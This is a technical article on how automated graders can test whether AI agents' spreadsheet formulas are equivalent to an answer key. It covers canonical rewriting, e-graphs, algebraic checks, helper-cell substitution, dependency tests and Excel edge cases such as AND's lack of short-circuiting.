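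Conditional formulas need their own rules for synonyms. `=IF(B4=0,0,D4/B4)` and `=IF(B4<>0,D4/B4,0)` do the same thing, so the grader has to rewrite both with the same test. *Automated Refactoring of Nested-IF Formulae in Spreadsheets* (2017) suggests that such rules can work on a large scale. The researchers automatically rewrote nested IF formulas from a collection of more than 10 million. They checked 2,000 random pairs by hand, compared the old and new values in the files, and found no errors.

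The hand check makes frequent errors unlikely, but it can't rule out rare ones. If 0.15% of the rewritten formulas were wrong, or about 15,000 in 10 million, a sample of 2,000 would have a one in twenty chance of containing none of them. Comparing values covers far more formulas, but it only tests whether they match on the data already in the files.

If two formulas have the same canonical form, they are equivalent, provided every rewrite was valid. Some rewrite rules fail for blank cells, text or zero divisors. Formulas with different canonical forms may still be equivalent. For example, after all the steps above, `=D6+D6*E1` is still a sum and `=D6*(1+E1)` is still a product, although they always come to the same amount. Multiplying out every product of sums would give these two the same form, but it can produce very long formulas. A product of ten two-term sums expands to 1,024 terms.

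### Why the order of rewriting matters

Suppose an agent writes `=(B2*2)/2` and the answer key has `=B2`. The grader has a rule that cancels equal factors, turning (x\*y)/y into x. It also has a rule that turns x\*2 into x+x, so that agents who double a number by adding it to itself get credit.

If the grader cancels first, it reaches `B2` and accepts the answer. If it applies the doubling rule first, it gets `(B2+B2)/2`, which doesn't fit the pattern for cancelling, so it rejects the answer. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the same example from compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run. A compiler may replace multiplication by 2 with a faster operation on binary digits, and then it can no longer cancel the 2s.

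Cancelling first would let the grader accept this agent's formula, but not `=(B2+B2)/2`. That formula needs the doubling rule in reverse, and a grader with the rule in both directions could keep rewriting `B2*2` as `B2+B2` and back forever.

Better rules avoid part of the problem. If the grader rewrites division as multiplication by a reciprocal, `(B2*2)/2` becomes `B2*2*(1/2)`, and the constants multiply to 1. But each new rule for another function can interfere with the existing ones, so the developer has to check the whole set again.

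### Equality saturation

Equality saturation avoids choosing an order by keeping all the forms at once. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes. Each class contains one or more nodes, and a node is a function or operator whose arguments are themselves classes (*Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, 2026). This saves a lot of space. If one class holds three ways to write a price and another holds four ways to write a quantity, a single multiplication node represents all twelve products.

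For `(B2*2)/2`, the e-graph starts with four classes:

```
class 1:  B2
class 2:  2
class 3:  class 1 * class 2
class 4:  class 3 / class 2
```

The doubling rule adds the node `class 1 + class 1` to class 3, and the original product stays where it was. A second rule, which turns `(x*y)/z` into `x*(y/z)`, creates a class 5 for `2/2` and adds `class 1 * class 5` to class 4. A third rule puts the number 1 into class 5, because any nonzero number divided by itself is 1. Willsey and colleagues' library, also called egg, allows a rule to depend on such facts about a class. The rule that `x*1` equals `x` then merges class 4 with class 1. `B2` and `(B2*2)/2` are now in the same class, and the result doesn't depend on when the doubling rule ran.

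To compare two formulas, a grader would add both to one e-graph, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and check whether the formulas are in the same class. *HEC* (2025) uses this test to verify that transforming a program's code hasn't changed what it does. UW PLSE's *Custom Data Structures in E-Graphs* (2026) uses a related tool to check whether 2\*(x+3) equals 6+2\*x, which is close to what a spreadsheet grader needs.

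The test can also be fast. Willsey and colleagues ran it on a set of equations from a system that speeds up deep learning models. Z3, a general-purpose theorem prover, took 24.65 seconds to verify them, and egg took 1.56 seconds.

However, *rEGGression* (2025) notes that some rules make the e-graph grow without end, so programs usually stop at a time limit. Two formulas in the same class are equal if the rules are valid. If they are in different classes, they may be unequal, or the grader may lack a rule or have stopped too early, so it should mark the pair undecided rather than wrong.

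According to *HEC*, researchers have used equality saturation for compilers, hardware design and theorem proving. Nobody seems to have published an application to spreadsheet formulas. Database queries are perhaps the most similar case, since they also filter and add up tables. *Learned Graph Rewriting with Equality Saturation* (2024) applies the technique to them but warns that this isn't trivial. Existing tools would probably need little change to handle arithmetic like the order sheet's. Writing valid rules for Excel's lookup, date and text functions would be more work.

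### Algebra and unfamiliar functions

A grader's developer can use an existing algebra library instead of writing the rules of algebra. *PySheetGrader*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus, uses SymPy, an open-source Python algebra library. The teacher attaches a note to each graded cell in the key to say how to mark it. If the note specifies a formula comparison, the program compares the student's formula with the key's, then with any alternatives the teacher has put in other cells.

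Hakan Erdogmus, who teaches at the campus, describes a grader of this design in an interview with the teaching platform Vocareum. The grader accepts any formula that is "mathematically reducible" to the one in the key. He considers this important because a correct solution can take infinitely many forms.

A common way to run such a check with SymPy is to subtract one expression from the other, simplify, and check whether the result is zero, as cobi-inc's *Math Grader* does. For the order sheet, the difference between `D6*(1+E1)` and `D6+D6*E1` expands to D6 + D6×E1 − D6 − D6×E1, which is zero. Isaac Physics' *Marking Maths, Part 2*, which is about marking students' equations with SymPy, distinguishes this kind of equality from reordering. Sorting can match x+y with y+x, but matching (x+y)² with x²+2xy+y² requires algebra.

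PySheetGrader's documentation includes an example where the algebraic comparison fails to match two equivalent formulas. The answer key has `=ROUNDUP(B2/100,B4)` and the student has `=ROUNDUP(B2*0.01,B4)`. ROUNDUP rounds a number away from zero, to the number of decimal places given in B4. Dividing by 100 and multiplying by 0.01 are mathematically the same, but the formula comparison marks the student wrong. According to cmusv, this happens because ROUNDUP is a custom function for SymPy and the two formulas pass different expressions to it.

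Without ROUNDUP, subtraction would show that the formulas are equivalent, because B2/100 − B2×0.01 is B2 × (1/100 − 0.01), or zero. Inside ROUNDUP, the two expressions can't cancel this way. SymPy treats an unfamiliar function as only a name with arguments, so the difference between two calls is zero only if SymPy recognizes their arguments as the same. Notation can prevent this, because SymPy's documentation shows that its parser turns 1/2 into an exact fraction but normally turns a decimal such as 0.01 into an approximate number.

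This failure looks easy to repair. The grader could turn decimals into fractions and simplify the arguments before it compares the functions around them. If a function always returns the same result for the same inputs, the grader can treat two calls with equal arguments as equal, even without the function's definition. E-graphs have this principle, called congruence, built in.

The repair doesn't help when the equality depends on what the function does. For any amount of zero or more, `ROUNDUP(B2,0)+1` equals `ROUNDUP(B2+1,0)`, but a program can't derive this from the arguments alone. Someone has to supply rules for ROUNDUP and every other function that agents are likely to use. The project handles the ROUNDUP pair by running the student's formula on test inputs.

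### Similarity scores and partial credit

Some graders score how close a formula is to the key instead of giving a yes or no. *Automatic Grading System for Spreadsheet Formula* (Yunastrian, Akbar and Arifiansyah, 2020) describes a grader that calculates the similarity between the student's formula and the key's. The paper's index terms include "string similarity", so the program probably compares text rather than trees. It passed all 43 of its test cases, which indicates that it works as intended but doesn't show that similar formulas are correct.

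The usual measure for comparing trees is tree edit distance, the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turn one tree into the other. To get a score between 0 and 1, a grader can divide the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtract the result from 1. The same calculation works for text, with characters in place of nodes.

The table shows scores for four answers for D6, where the key has `=SUM(D2:D5)`. Each range counts as one leaf, and the text scores leave out the equals sign.

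| Agent's formula in D6 | Result | Correct | Tree edits | Tree similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(D2:D4)` | 130 | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| `=AVERAGE(D2:D5)` | 47.5 | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `=D2+D3+D4+D5` | 190 | yes | 7 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)` | 190 | yes | 3 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Both wrong formulas score higher than both correct ones, whether the grader compares trees or text. Changing the pass mark can't fix this, because `=SUM(D2:D4)` passes at any mark low enough for SUMPRODUCT to pass.

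Canonical forms help with only one of the correct answers. Rewriting makes `=D2+D3+D4+D5` identical to the key, so it scores 1. The SUMPRODUCT formula becomes a sum of four products and scores 0.08, because the key still refers to column D. The formula with the missing row rises from 0.50 to 0.80, since it now shares the plus sign and three of the four leaves with the key. In a sheet with 100 line totals, a sum that left out one of them would score 0.99, however large the missing amount was.

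In spreadsheet error detection, by contrast, a formula that nearly matches its neighbours often indicates an error, according to *ExceLint*. A cell that differs from the rest of its column by one reference is probably a mistake, while a completely different formula may be intentional.

Similarity is more informative as an average over many answers. Payan and colleagues found that the scripts they judged correct had higher text similarity to the reference, on average, than those they judged incorrect. But even averages can be misleading. T5, a smaller model they had trained on the task, scored higher than GPT-4 on every similarity measure, so it looked clearly better. Yet they accepted 52% of its scripts and 57% of GPT-4's, and with 200 test items, that gap is too small to show which model was better.

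Distances can also help a teacher see which mistakes are common. *Robust & Reliable Automated Feedback Using Tree Edit Distance* cites a project that mapped students' answers to a mathematics question by distance, with similar answers close together. Someone reviewing thousands of agent workbooks could group the rejected formulas in the same way and read a few from each group. The list of edits also shows which range to correct in `=SUM(D2:D4)`.

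Partial credit based on similarity measures how much of the key's wording an agent has reproduced. A teacher may want to reward this because a student who sums one row too few has probably understood the exercise. In a finished workbook, the same mistake gives a total of 130, which is 60 too low and no more usable because the formula scored 0.80.

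## Comparing calculations spread over several cells

Comparing formulas one cell at a time works only if both workbooks divide the calculation into the same cells. This is a safe assumption for copies of a form, because they all start from the same file. *Excelsior* (Paine, 2008) describes a program written for a US investment bank whose business customers apply for loans by filling in a copy of a spreadsheet. The program compares the formulas in each copy with those in the original to check for tampering.

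Agents often start with little of the workbook in place. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives them only the inputs, the instructions and a list of questions to answer, so they design the rest themselves. Few of their helper cells are likely to have a counterpart in the answer key.

In the order sheet, the SUMPRODUCT agent uses fewer helper cells than the key. Another agent might use more, for example by putting the tax in F7 as `=D6*E1` and the total with tax in D7 as `=D6+F7`. In a cell-by-cell comparison, the D7 formula differs from the key's and F7 has no counterpart in the key, but the total is still correct for any numbers.

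Comparing values has a similar problem if the grader also checks the helper cells. In *SheetAlign* (2026), Excel recalculates the agent's workbook, and a comparator then accepts it only if every cell in the target regions matches the reference. If the target were D2:D7, the SUMPRODUCT agent would again fail because it left the helper cells empty.

### Substituting until only inputs remain

The remedy is to remove the helper cells from both calculations before comparing them. The grader replaces each reference to a helper cell with that cell's formula, and repeats this until only input cells and constants are left. For the key's D7, the steps are:

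```
D6*(1+E1)
SUM(D2:D5)*(1+E1)                     replace D6
(D2+D3+D4+D5)*(1+E1)                  replace SUM
(B2*C2+B3*C3+B4*C4+B5*C5)*(1+E1)      replace D2 to D5
```

The SUMPRODUCT answer has no helper cells to replace, so one step is enough:

```
SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+E1)
(B2*C2+B3*C3+B4*C4+B5*C5)*(1+E1)      replace SUMPRODUCT
```

The two results are identical, so the formulas are equivalent as long as the inputs are numbers. The agent that left out row 4 ends with `(B2*C2+B3*C3+B5*C5)*(1+E1)`, which lacks the product `B4*C4`, although its D7 matched the key's character for character before the substitution. The typed 209 stays 209. The agent with the separate tax cell gets `D6+D6*E1` after the first step, so the grader also needs some algebra to match it with the key.

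Substitution is valid because, as Paine puts it, a spreadsheet is essentially a set of equations, such as D2 = B2\*C2. Removing D2 from that set works the same way as eliminating an unknown from simultaneous equations.

The grader has to substitute in the formula tree rather than the text. Pasting the text `D2+D3+D4+D5` over D6 would give `D2+D3+D4+D5*(1+E1)`, which taxes only the last line and comes to 196. In the tree, the whole sum replaces D6 under the multiplication.

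### The algorithm for a whole workbook

For two complete workbooks, the procedure has four steps.

1. Parse every formula and build a dependency graph for each workbook, with an arrow from each formula cell to the cells it reads.
2. Match the agent's input cells and output cells with the key's. Leave the helper cells unmatched.
3. Starting from each output cell, follow the arrows backwards and substitute until only input cells and constants remain.
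4. Put the two expanded trees in canonical form and compare them.

In a large sheet, the graph is easier to handle if each node stands for a group of copied formulas. Nassereldine and colleagues draw arrows between groups of matching formulas rather than between single cells. In the order sheet, D2:D5 becomes one node that reads B2:B5 and C2:C5. They note that the program has to split a group when two other groups read different parts of it. A grader has to do the same when an agent's D6 is `=D2+D3+D5`, because a single arrow from D6 to the whole group would hide the omission of D4.

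Matching the input cells is easy if the agent received them in a starting workbook and left them in place. If the agent moved them, the grader can match them by their labels, as it does for inserted rows. A cell that only repeats an input, such as `=E1` on a second sheet, disappears during substitution. But if an agent types 0.1 into G1 and uses G1 as its tax rate, G1 looks like an input cell that the key lacks. The grader should treat it as the constant 0.1. The agent's expanded formula then has 0.1 where the key's formula has E1, and the grader correctly marks them as different, because the agent's total stays at 209 when someone changes the rate in E1.

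### Keeping shared parts shared

Full substitution can produce enormous formulas. Suppose A1 holds an input, A2 contains `=A1+A1`, A3 contains `=A2+A2`, and so on for 30 formula cells. Each formula doubles the number of copies of A1, so the last cell expands to 2^30 copies, which is more than a billion.

Replacing cell references with the formulas in those cells can produce an enormous formula even in an ordinary model. In a loan schedule, each month's balance might be `=B2+B2*$E$1-$E$2`, the previous balance plus interest minus a payment. This formula refers to the previous balance twice, so after 360 months the expanded formula has 2^360 (a 109-digit number) copies of the opening balance. If the agent writes `=B2*(1+$E$1)-$E$2` instead, each month's formula refers to the previous balance once, and the expanded formula has only one copy.

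The grader can avoid the growth by storing each distinct expression once. Starting from the input cells, it gives every new expression a number and records it in a table. In the doubling chain, A1 gets number 1, A2 is "1 + 1" and gets number 2, and A3 is "2 + 2" and gets number 3. The last cell gets number 31. The grader then processes the agent's workbook with the same table. If the agent's output cell also gets number 31, the two expanded formulas are identical, and the grader has not had to write out either one.

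Some rewrites that produce canonical forms would undo the saving. If the grader flattens the nested sums in the doubling chain, it gets a single sum with a billion terms. To avoid this, it has to collect equal terms as it goes, so that A2 becomes 2×A1 and A3 becomes 4×A1.

The grader can also limit the work by stopping at helper cells that already match. In the loan schedule, it first shows that the agent's balance for month 1 is equivalent to the key's. It can then use one symbol, x, for both balances when it compares month 2. The key has x + x×rate − payment, and the agent has x×(1 + rate) − payment, which ordinary algebra can match. The whole schedule takes 360 small comparisons.

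A mismatch at a stopping point doesn't prove that the formulas differ. If an agent writes `=D6+SUM(D2:D5)*E1` in D7, the grader can't match it with `=D6*(1+E1)` while treating D6 as a symbol. It has to expand D6 in both formulas and compare them again.

### Checking which inputs a formula reaches

A faster test ignores the arithmetic and checks only whether the two output cells depend on the same input cells. The grader follows the cell references back from each output and lists the input cells it reaches. It visits each cell only once, which avoids repeated work when several formulas refer to the same cell.

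The key's D7 reaches nine input cells: B2:B5, C2:C5 and E1. The table shows what the test does with six other answers for D7.

| Agent's answer for D7 | Difference from the key's nine inputs | Same-inputs test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| typed 209 | all nine missing | fails | no |
| `=D6*(1+E1)`, with D6 `=D2+D3+D5` | B4 and C4 missing | fails | no |
| `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)*(1+E1)` | none | passes | yes |
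| `=D6*(1-E1)` | none | passes | no |
| `=SUMPRODUCT(B:B,C:C)*(1+E1)` | all other cells in columns B and C added | fails | yes |
| `=AVERAGE(D2:D5)*ROWS(A2:A5)*(1+E1)` | A2:A5 added | fails | yes |

The test catches the missing row even though the total is 209, because D2+D3+D5 omits row 4. It can't catch the fourth answer, which subtracts the tax, because it doesn't check what the formula does with the cells.

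The last two answers are false rejections. The whole-column ranges include headers and empty cells, which SUMPRODUCT treats as zeros. Trimming the columns to their filled cells would still leave the headers in B1 and C1, so the grader also has to drop text cells. The last answer refers to A2:A5 only to count its rows with ROWS, which returns four whatever the cells contain.

If the key's own formula has a reference with no effect, the test also rejects every simpler formula that leaves it out. Still, a missing input is generally better evidence of a mistake than an extra one. An extra cell may not affect the result, but an answer that doesn't reference the price in row 4 can't update when that price changes.

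If a student's formula doesn't match any stored answer, Macquarie University's marking script applies the same-inputs test, checking whether the formula uses the same input cells as the official one. The script tries both formulas on random inputs only if they pass this test, so it would not correct either of the false rejections in the table. It would be safer to treat a difference in input cells as a reason for closer checking.

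A test that doesn't follow references through helper cells would reject the SUMPRODUCT answer. The key's D7 refers directly to D6 and E1, while the SUMPRODUCT formula refers directly to E1 and the eight cells holding units and prices.

### Reference vectors

*ExceLint*, the error-finding tool that compares formulas by where their references point, records each reference as four numbers, (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δc), called a reference vector. Δx and Δy are the distances in columns and rows. Δz is 1 if the reference points to another sheet and 0 if it doesn't, and Δc indicates whether a constant is present.

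In the key's D6, `=SUM(D2:D5)` has four vectors:

```
(0,-4,0,0)  (0,-3,0,0)  (0,-2,0,0)  (0,-1,0,0)
```

The chain `=D2+D3+D4+D5` has the same four vectors, so the two formulas match without rewriting. `=D2+D3+D5` lacks the vector (0,−2,0,0), so D4 is the missing cell.

To save time, the tool adds up a formula's vectors and compares only the totals, called fingerprints. The key's D6 has the fingerprint (0,−10,0,0), and the formula without row 4 has (0,−8,0,0). Different fingerprints always mean different references, but different references can also produce the same fingerprint. *ExceLint* gives the example of `=SUM(A1:B1)` in C1 and `=ABS(A1)` in D1, which both have the fingerprint (−3,0,0,0). In its 70 test spreadsheets, such collisions affected 0.33% of the fingerprints in a workbook on average. The tool needs the shortcut because it compares cells repeatedly while a user waits. A grader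 compares each pair only once, so it has time to compare the full sets of vectors and less reason to accept even this small risk.

Reference vectors work best for filled columns. All four formulas in D2:D5 have the vectors (−2,0,0,0) and (−1,0,0,0), so a cell that someone overwrote with a different reference stands out. The vectors are less useful for comparing D7 across the two workbooks, because they record only direct references. The SUMPRODUCT formula has nine vectors and the key's formula has two. The grader would have to substitute the helper cells first and then compare which cells the expanded formulas refer to. It would also have to decide beforehand how to treat dollar signs, since the tool measures absolute references from the corner of the sheet rather than from the formula.

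### References that depend on values

Some formulas don't always depend on the same cells. INDIRECT turns text into a reference, so `=SUM(INDIRECT("D2:D"&F1))` adds D2:D5 if F1 contains 5, and D2:D4 if it contains 4. OFFSET can also refer to different cells when its row or column counts come from other cells. The dependency graph then changes with the data, so the grader can't draw it from the formulas alone.

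Functions that choose from a stated set of cells are easier to handle than INDIRECT, whose target could be any cell in the workbook. For example, `=IF(A2="ok",B2,C2)` uses either B2 or C2, so a grader can record both as dependencies without missing anything.

How much the grader can determine depends on what controls the target. `INDIRECT("D2:D5")` contains only constants, so the grader can replace it with D2:D5. If F1 is an input cell that may hold only 2, 3, 4 or 5, the grader can compare the formulas once for each value. If the key is `=SUM(D2:D5)`, they match only when F1 is 5. If F1 can hold anything, or contains a long formula, the grader can recalculate the workbook and record which cells the INDIRECT formula reads, but the resulting graph is valid only for that data.

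Two formulas that give the same result now may give different results after someone edits the sheet. If someone inserts an order line between rows 3 and 4, Excel expands `SUM(D2:D5)` to `SUM(D2:D6)`. But Excel doesn't change text inside quotation marks, so `SUM(INDIRECT("D2:D5"))` leaves out the last order line.

### Circular references

Substitution works only if following the arrows backwards eventually leads to input cells. *ExceLint* also treats the dependency graph as having no loops. But financial models sometimes contain loops on purpose. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to estimate a company's value by discounting future cash flows at the average cost of its capital. That cost depends on the value of the company's equity, which in turn depends on the cost of capital.

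The order sheet would contain a smaller loop if a sales agent received 5% of the final invoice and the invoice included that commission. Suppose the key has `=5%*D9` in D8 for the commission and `=D7+D8` in D9 for the invoice. Expanding D9 gives `D7+5%*D9`, which contains D9 again, so the substitution never ends. With iterative calculation switched on, Excel recalculates the loop repeatedly, and D9 goes from 209 to 219.45 to 219.97 and settles at 220.

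A grader has found a loop when it returns to a cell it is still expanding. It then cuts the loop there and treats that cell as an unknown. If the agent's workbook has the same loop, the grader cuts both at the same cell and compares the formulas for one pass around it. If they match, both workbooks contain the same equations. The workbooks' results may still differ, because equations can have more than one solution and Excel may stop iterating before the values settle.

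The agent may also have solved the equation by hand and written `=D7/0.95` in D9. This gives 220 without a loop, but the formula doesn't resemble what the grader gets by following the key's loop once. The grader can instead put the agent's result into the key's formulas and check whether they return the same value. For 220, the commission is 11, and 209 + 11 is 220, so the result passes for the current data. The same check catches a mistake that Poeltl and colleagues describe, in which someone guesses an equity value of $60 million, calculates $80 million from it, and reports that figure without repeating the calculation.

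### Results in another cell

These comparisons all require the grader to know which cell holds the answer. Macquarie University's script compares only cells with the same address, so an agent that puts the total with tax in G2 instead of the expected cell gets no credit. Misplaced results accounted for 26.2% of the 1,858 failed runs that *Back to the Future* analyzed for one group of agents.

If the task names the cell for the result, putting the result elsewhere is a fault, because another sheet or a report may use that cell. If the task doesn't name a cell, the grader has to find the result. The label is the most natural guide, but the dependency graph also helps, because a final result is often a formula cell that no other formula uses. In the key, D7 is the only such cell. Once the grader has found the matching cell in the agent's sheet, it can rewrite the agent's formulas with the key's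 addresses. Paine's language has an operator that does this by moving a set of equations from one range of cells to another.

The grader could also expand every formula in the agent's workbook and look for one that matches the key's expanded D7. That would find the result wherever it is, but the match might be in a forgotten scratch cell while the cell labelled "Total with tax" shows something else. Whoever uses the workbook will read the labelled cell, so the grader should give it priority.

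Task designers can avoid most of the search by asking for results in set places. Poeltl and colleagues put questions in the starting workbook and compare the agent's answers with the correct ones, so the agent can arrange the model behind those answers in any way. Whether a reader can follow that model, or a single long formula used instead, is a separate question of style.

### Carried-forward errors

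When a helper cell is wrong, the cells that depend on it usually have wrong values too, even if their own formulas are correct. Suppose an agent writes `=SUM(D2:D4)` in D6 and `=D6*(1+E1)` in D7. D6 comes to 130 instead of 190, and D7 to 143 instead of 209. A grader that compares values counts two errors, although the agent made one. Full substitution also rejects both cells, because both expanded formulas leave out the same product.

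In larger models, a single mistake can make many more cells wrong. The company valuation task in *MBABench-2.0* covers 3,653 days, and Poeltl and colleagues note that leaving one $100 expense out of the cash flow makes every later day wrong. Tasks in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* require changes to 593.5 cells on average, so the share of matching cells may depend heavily on whether a mistake comes early or late in the calculation.

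*AvalancheBench* (2026) tests agents on connected questions about business data rather than spreadsheets, and it separates failures where an error begins from failures caused by an earlier error. Agents lost a large share of their points to errors that spread, and most of those losses came from failures caused by an earlier error. A wrong result didn't cause every later question that reused it to fail, because some didn't depend on the part that was wrong.

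Teachers have long dealt with errors that carry into later steps by marking each step separately. In the exam described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), teaching assistants had instructions to re-check later calculations using the student's incorrect value. They usually gave full credit for the later part if the method was right.

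PySheetGrader's "relative" rule does the same. According to cmusv, the program evaluates the key's formula with the values in the submission's cells and compares the result with the submitted value. For the wrong D6, it calculates the key's `SUM(D2:D5)` from the agent's D2:D5, gets 190, and rejects the agent's 130. For D7, it calculates the key's `D6*(1+E1)` from the agent's D6, gets 143, and accepts the agent's 143, so the agent loses marks only for D6.

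The rule gives less sensible marks if the agent's workbook has a different structure. The table compares it with a plain value comparison.

| Agent's D6 | Agent's D7 | Value comparison | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(D2:D4)`, 130 | `=D6*(1+E1)`, 143 | both wrong | D6 wrong, D7 right |
| `=SUM(D2:D4)`, 130 | typed 143 | both wrong | D6 wrong, D7 right |
| `=SUM(D2:D4)`, 130 | SUMPRODUCT formula, 209 | D6 wrong, D7 right | both wrong |
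| empty | SUMPRODUCT formula, 209 | D6 wrong, D7 right | both wrong |
| `=D2+D3+D5`, 190 | `=D6*(1+E1)`, 209 | both right | both right |

The stricter version of the rule, "relative_f", also requires a formula in the cell, so it rejects the typed 143. Neither version can accept the SUMPRODUCT formula in the third and fourth rows. The rule requires D7 to follow from D6, so it checks for 143 in one case and 0 in the other, and rejects the correct total. In the last row, the rule does not detect the omitted order line because it compares values on the current data, where that line is zero.

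A teacher can instead have PySheetGrader withhold credit for a later cell by listing prerequisite cells that must be correct before the program grades it. If D6 were a prerequisite for D7, the agent in the first row would get nothing for either cell.

The relative rule is more informative for giving partial credit or finding where agents go wrong, because it identifies D6 as the source of the error. It is too lenient for deciding whether someone can use the workbook, since the invoice still shows 143. A grader can report both results by comparing the final output in full and using the relative rule to locate the first wrong cell.

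## Formulas that agree on most inputs but not on all

Canonical forms, e-graphs and substitution all replace one formula with another that should give the same result. Many of these replacements work for ordinary numbers but fail when a cell is empty or contains zero or text. A grader needs some of them to avoid rejecting a lot of correct work, but if it applies them without conditions, it will accept formulas that break on such inputs.

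### A nested IF and an IF with AND

Frost and Matta (2018), in *Automated Assessment with Formative Feedback using Excel*, give an example of two valid ways to write one formula. In some cases, they write, a nested IF is logically equivalent to an IF combined with AND. They don't list the cases, but a formula that divides shows where the equivalence ends:

```
=IF(B2<>0,IF(A2/B2>1,"yes","no"),"no")
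=IF(AND(B2<>0,A2/B2>1),"yes","no")
```

If A2 is 6 and B2 is 3, both formulas return "yes". If B2 is 0, the first returns "no" and the second returns #DIV/0!. IF calculates only the branch it needs, so the first formula never reaches the division. AND calculates all its arguments, and an error in one of them becomes the result. The two formulas are equivalent if B2 is never 0.

Microsoft's *AND function* doesn't mention that AND can return an error even when an earlier condition is false, so the evidence for Excel comes from users. On Microsoft's forum, yushang (2023) asked in *AND short circuit?* whether AND stops at the first false condition, and another user reported that `=AND(FALSE,3/0)` returns #DIV/0!. Other spreadsheet programs do the same. According to the thread *Calc AND function bug or design flaw?*, a developer closed a LibreOffice bug report about it because the behaviour is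 correct and matches other applications. AND in Gnumeric, another free spreadsheet program, returns the first error among its arguments, according to GNOME.

The order of the tests in a nested IF matters too. `=IF(A2/B2>1,IF(B2<>0,"yes","no"),"no")` divides before it checks B2, so it returns #DIV/0! when B2 is 0. A grader therefore can't sort nested tests the way it sorts the terms of a sum.

A nested IF and an IF with AND can return different results when a cell is blank, without either producing an error. Suppose A1 contains TRUE and B1 is blank. `=IF(A1,IF(B1,"yes","no"),"no")` returns "no", because IF treats the blank as FALSE. `=IF(AND(A1,B1),"yes","no")` returns "yes", because AND ignores blank cells, as Microsoft documents. The two formulas are equivalent if both cells always contain TRUE or FALSE.

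IFS, which takes a list of conditions and results, is a closer substitute for a nested IF. The grader in *A System to Automate Scaffolding and Formative Assessment While Preventing Plagiarism* (Frost, Matta and Kenyo, 2021) accepts either one if it gives the right answer and depends on the right input cells. They are most likely to differ when no condition is true. If A1 is 3, `=IF(A1>10,"high",IF(A1>5,"middle"))` returns FALSE, while `=IFS(A1>10,"high",A1>5,"middle")` returns #N/A. They are equivalent if at least one condition always holds.

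A rarer difference between IF and IFS affects recursive functions, which call themselves. Dean (2023), in *Excel IFS short circuit evaluation*, wrote the same recursive function with IF and with IFS. For an input of 0, where the function should stop at once, the IF version returned 0 but the IFS version returned #NUM! because IFS kept evaluating the next call. Few agents are likely to write recursive functions, so a grader can usually ignore this difference.

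### Text, blanks and hidden errors

The table lists other pairs that look interchangeable. A1 and A2 stand for any two cells, and columns B to D are from the order sheet. For the lookup, G2:G4 holds the product codes 10, 20 and 30, H2:H4 holds their prices (5, 4 and 8), and F2 holds the code to look up.

| First formula | Second formula | Input that separates them | First result | Second result | Equivalent if |
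|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=A1+A2` | `=SUM(A1:A2)` | A1 is 5, A2 is "n/a" | #VALUE! | 5 | both cells are numbers or blank |
| `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5*C2:C5)` | `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:B5,C2:C5)` | C4 is "n/a" | #VALUE! | 190 | both ranges contain only numbers or blanks |
| `=AVERAGE(C2:C5)` | `=SUM(C2:C5)/ROWS(C2:C5)` | C4 is blank | 3.67 | 2.75 | every cell is a number |
| `=VLOOKUP(F2,G2:H4,2)` | `=INDEX(H2:H4,MATCH(F2,G2:G4,0))` | F2 is 25 | 4 | #N/A | the codes are in ascending order without repeats, and F2 is one of them |
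| `=SUM(D2:D5)` | `=SUBTOTAL(9,D2:D5)` | a filter hides row 3 | 190 | 110 | no filter hides a row and the range contains no other SUBTOTAL |
| `=A1/A1` | `=1` | A1 is 0 | #DIV/0! | 1 | A1 is a number other than zero |
| `=IFERROR(D4/B4,0)` | `=IF(B4=0,0,D4/B4)` | B4 is 5, C4 is "n/a" | 0 | #VALUE! | division by zero is the only possible error |

Text that looks like a number is more dangerous than "n/a", because it doesn't cause an error. If A1 contains the number 5 and A2 contains the text "7", perhaps from an imported file, `=A1+A2` converts the text and returns 12, while `=SUM(A1:A2)` ignores it and returns 5.

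Substituting formulas for helper cells can also change the result when a helper cell contains text. Suppose A1 contains 5 and A2 contains the formula `="7"`. `=SUM(A1,A2)` returns 5, because SUM ignores text in cells it refers to. After substitution, `=SUM(A1,"7")` returns 12, because SUM converts text written directly in the formula to a number.

For averages, the grader has to distinguish blanks from zeros. AVERAGE skips a blank price but counts a typed 0, so both formulas in the table return 2.75 if the missing price is entered as 0. Frost and colleagues' 2021 grader accepts SUM divided by COUNT in place of AVERAGE. This is safer than dividing by ROWS because COUNT also skips blanks and text. Dividing by ROWS would be safe for D2:D5 in the answer key, where every cell contains a multiplication, so none is blank.

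VLOOKUP looks for an approximate match unless its last argument is FALSE. An approximate match uses the row with the largest code that isn't above the one requested, so if code 25 isn't in the list, the formula can return the price of code 20. Microsoft's *Excel performance* warns that the list must be in ascending order for this to work. If an agent omits FALSE, its formula may return the right prices while the list is sorted but fail after someone adds a product at the bottom.

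Even published pairs of formulas need checking. Microsoft prints a VLOOKUP formula and an INDEX formula that are supposed to be interchangeable. Both are meant to look up the value in A1 and return the matching entry from the third column of a table that starts in row 2 of a sheet named Data. But the INDEX formula finds the row with `MATCH(A1,$A$1:$A$1000,0)`. Because this range doesn't name the Data sheet, MATCH searches column A of the formula's own sheet and finds A1 itself in the first position. The formula therefore returns C2 of the Data sheet, whatever value A1 contains. This is presumably a slip, and changing the range to `Data!$A$2:$A$1000` makes the two formulas equivalent. If a developer copied the printed pair into a list of accepted variants, the grader would accept wrong formulas.

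SUBTOTAL's result depends on which rows are filtered out, as well as on cell values. If someone filters the order sheet to hide row 3, SUBTOTAL drops that row's 80 even though no input has changed. This may be what the user wants for a total under a filtered list, but it is probably a mistake for an invoice.

Many longer simplifications use the rule that A1/A1 equals 1. Since D4 contains `=B4*C4`, a grader that cancels B4 reduces `=D4/B4` to `=C4`. Row 4 of the order sheet currently has zero units, so `=D4/B4` returns #DIV/0!, while `=C4` returns the price, 8.

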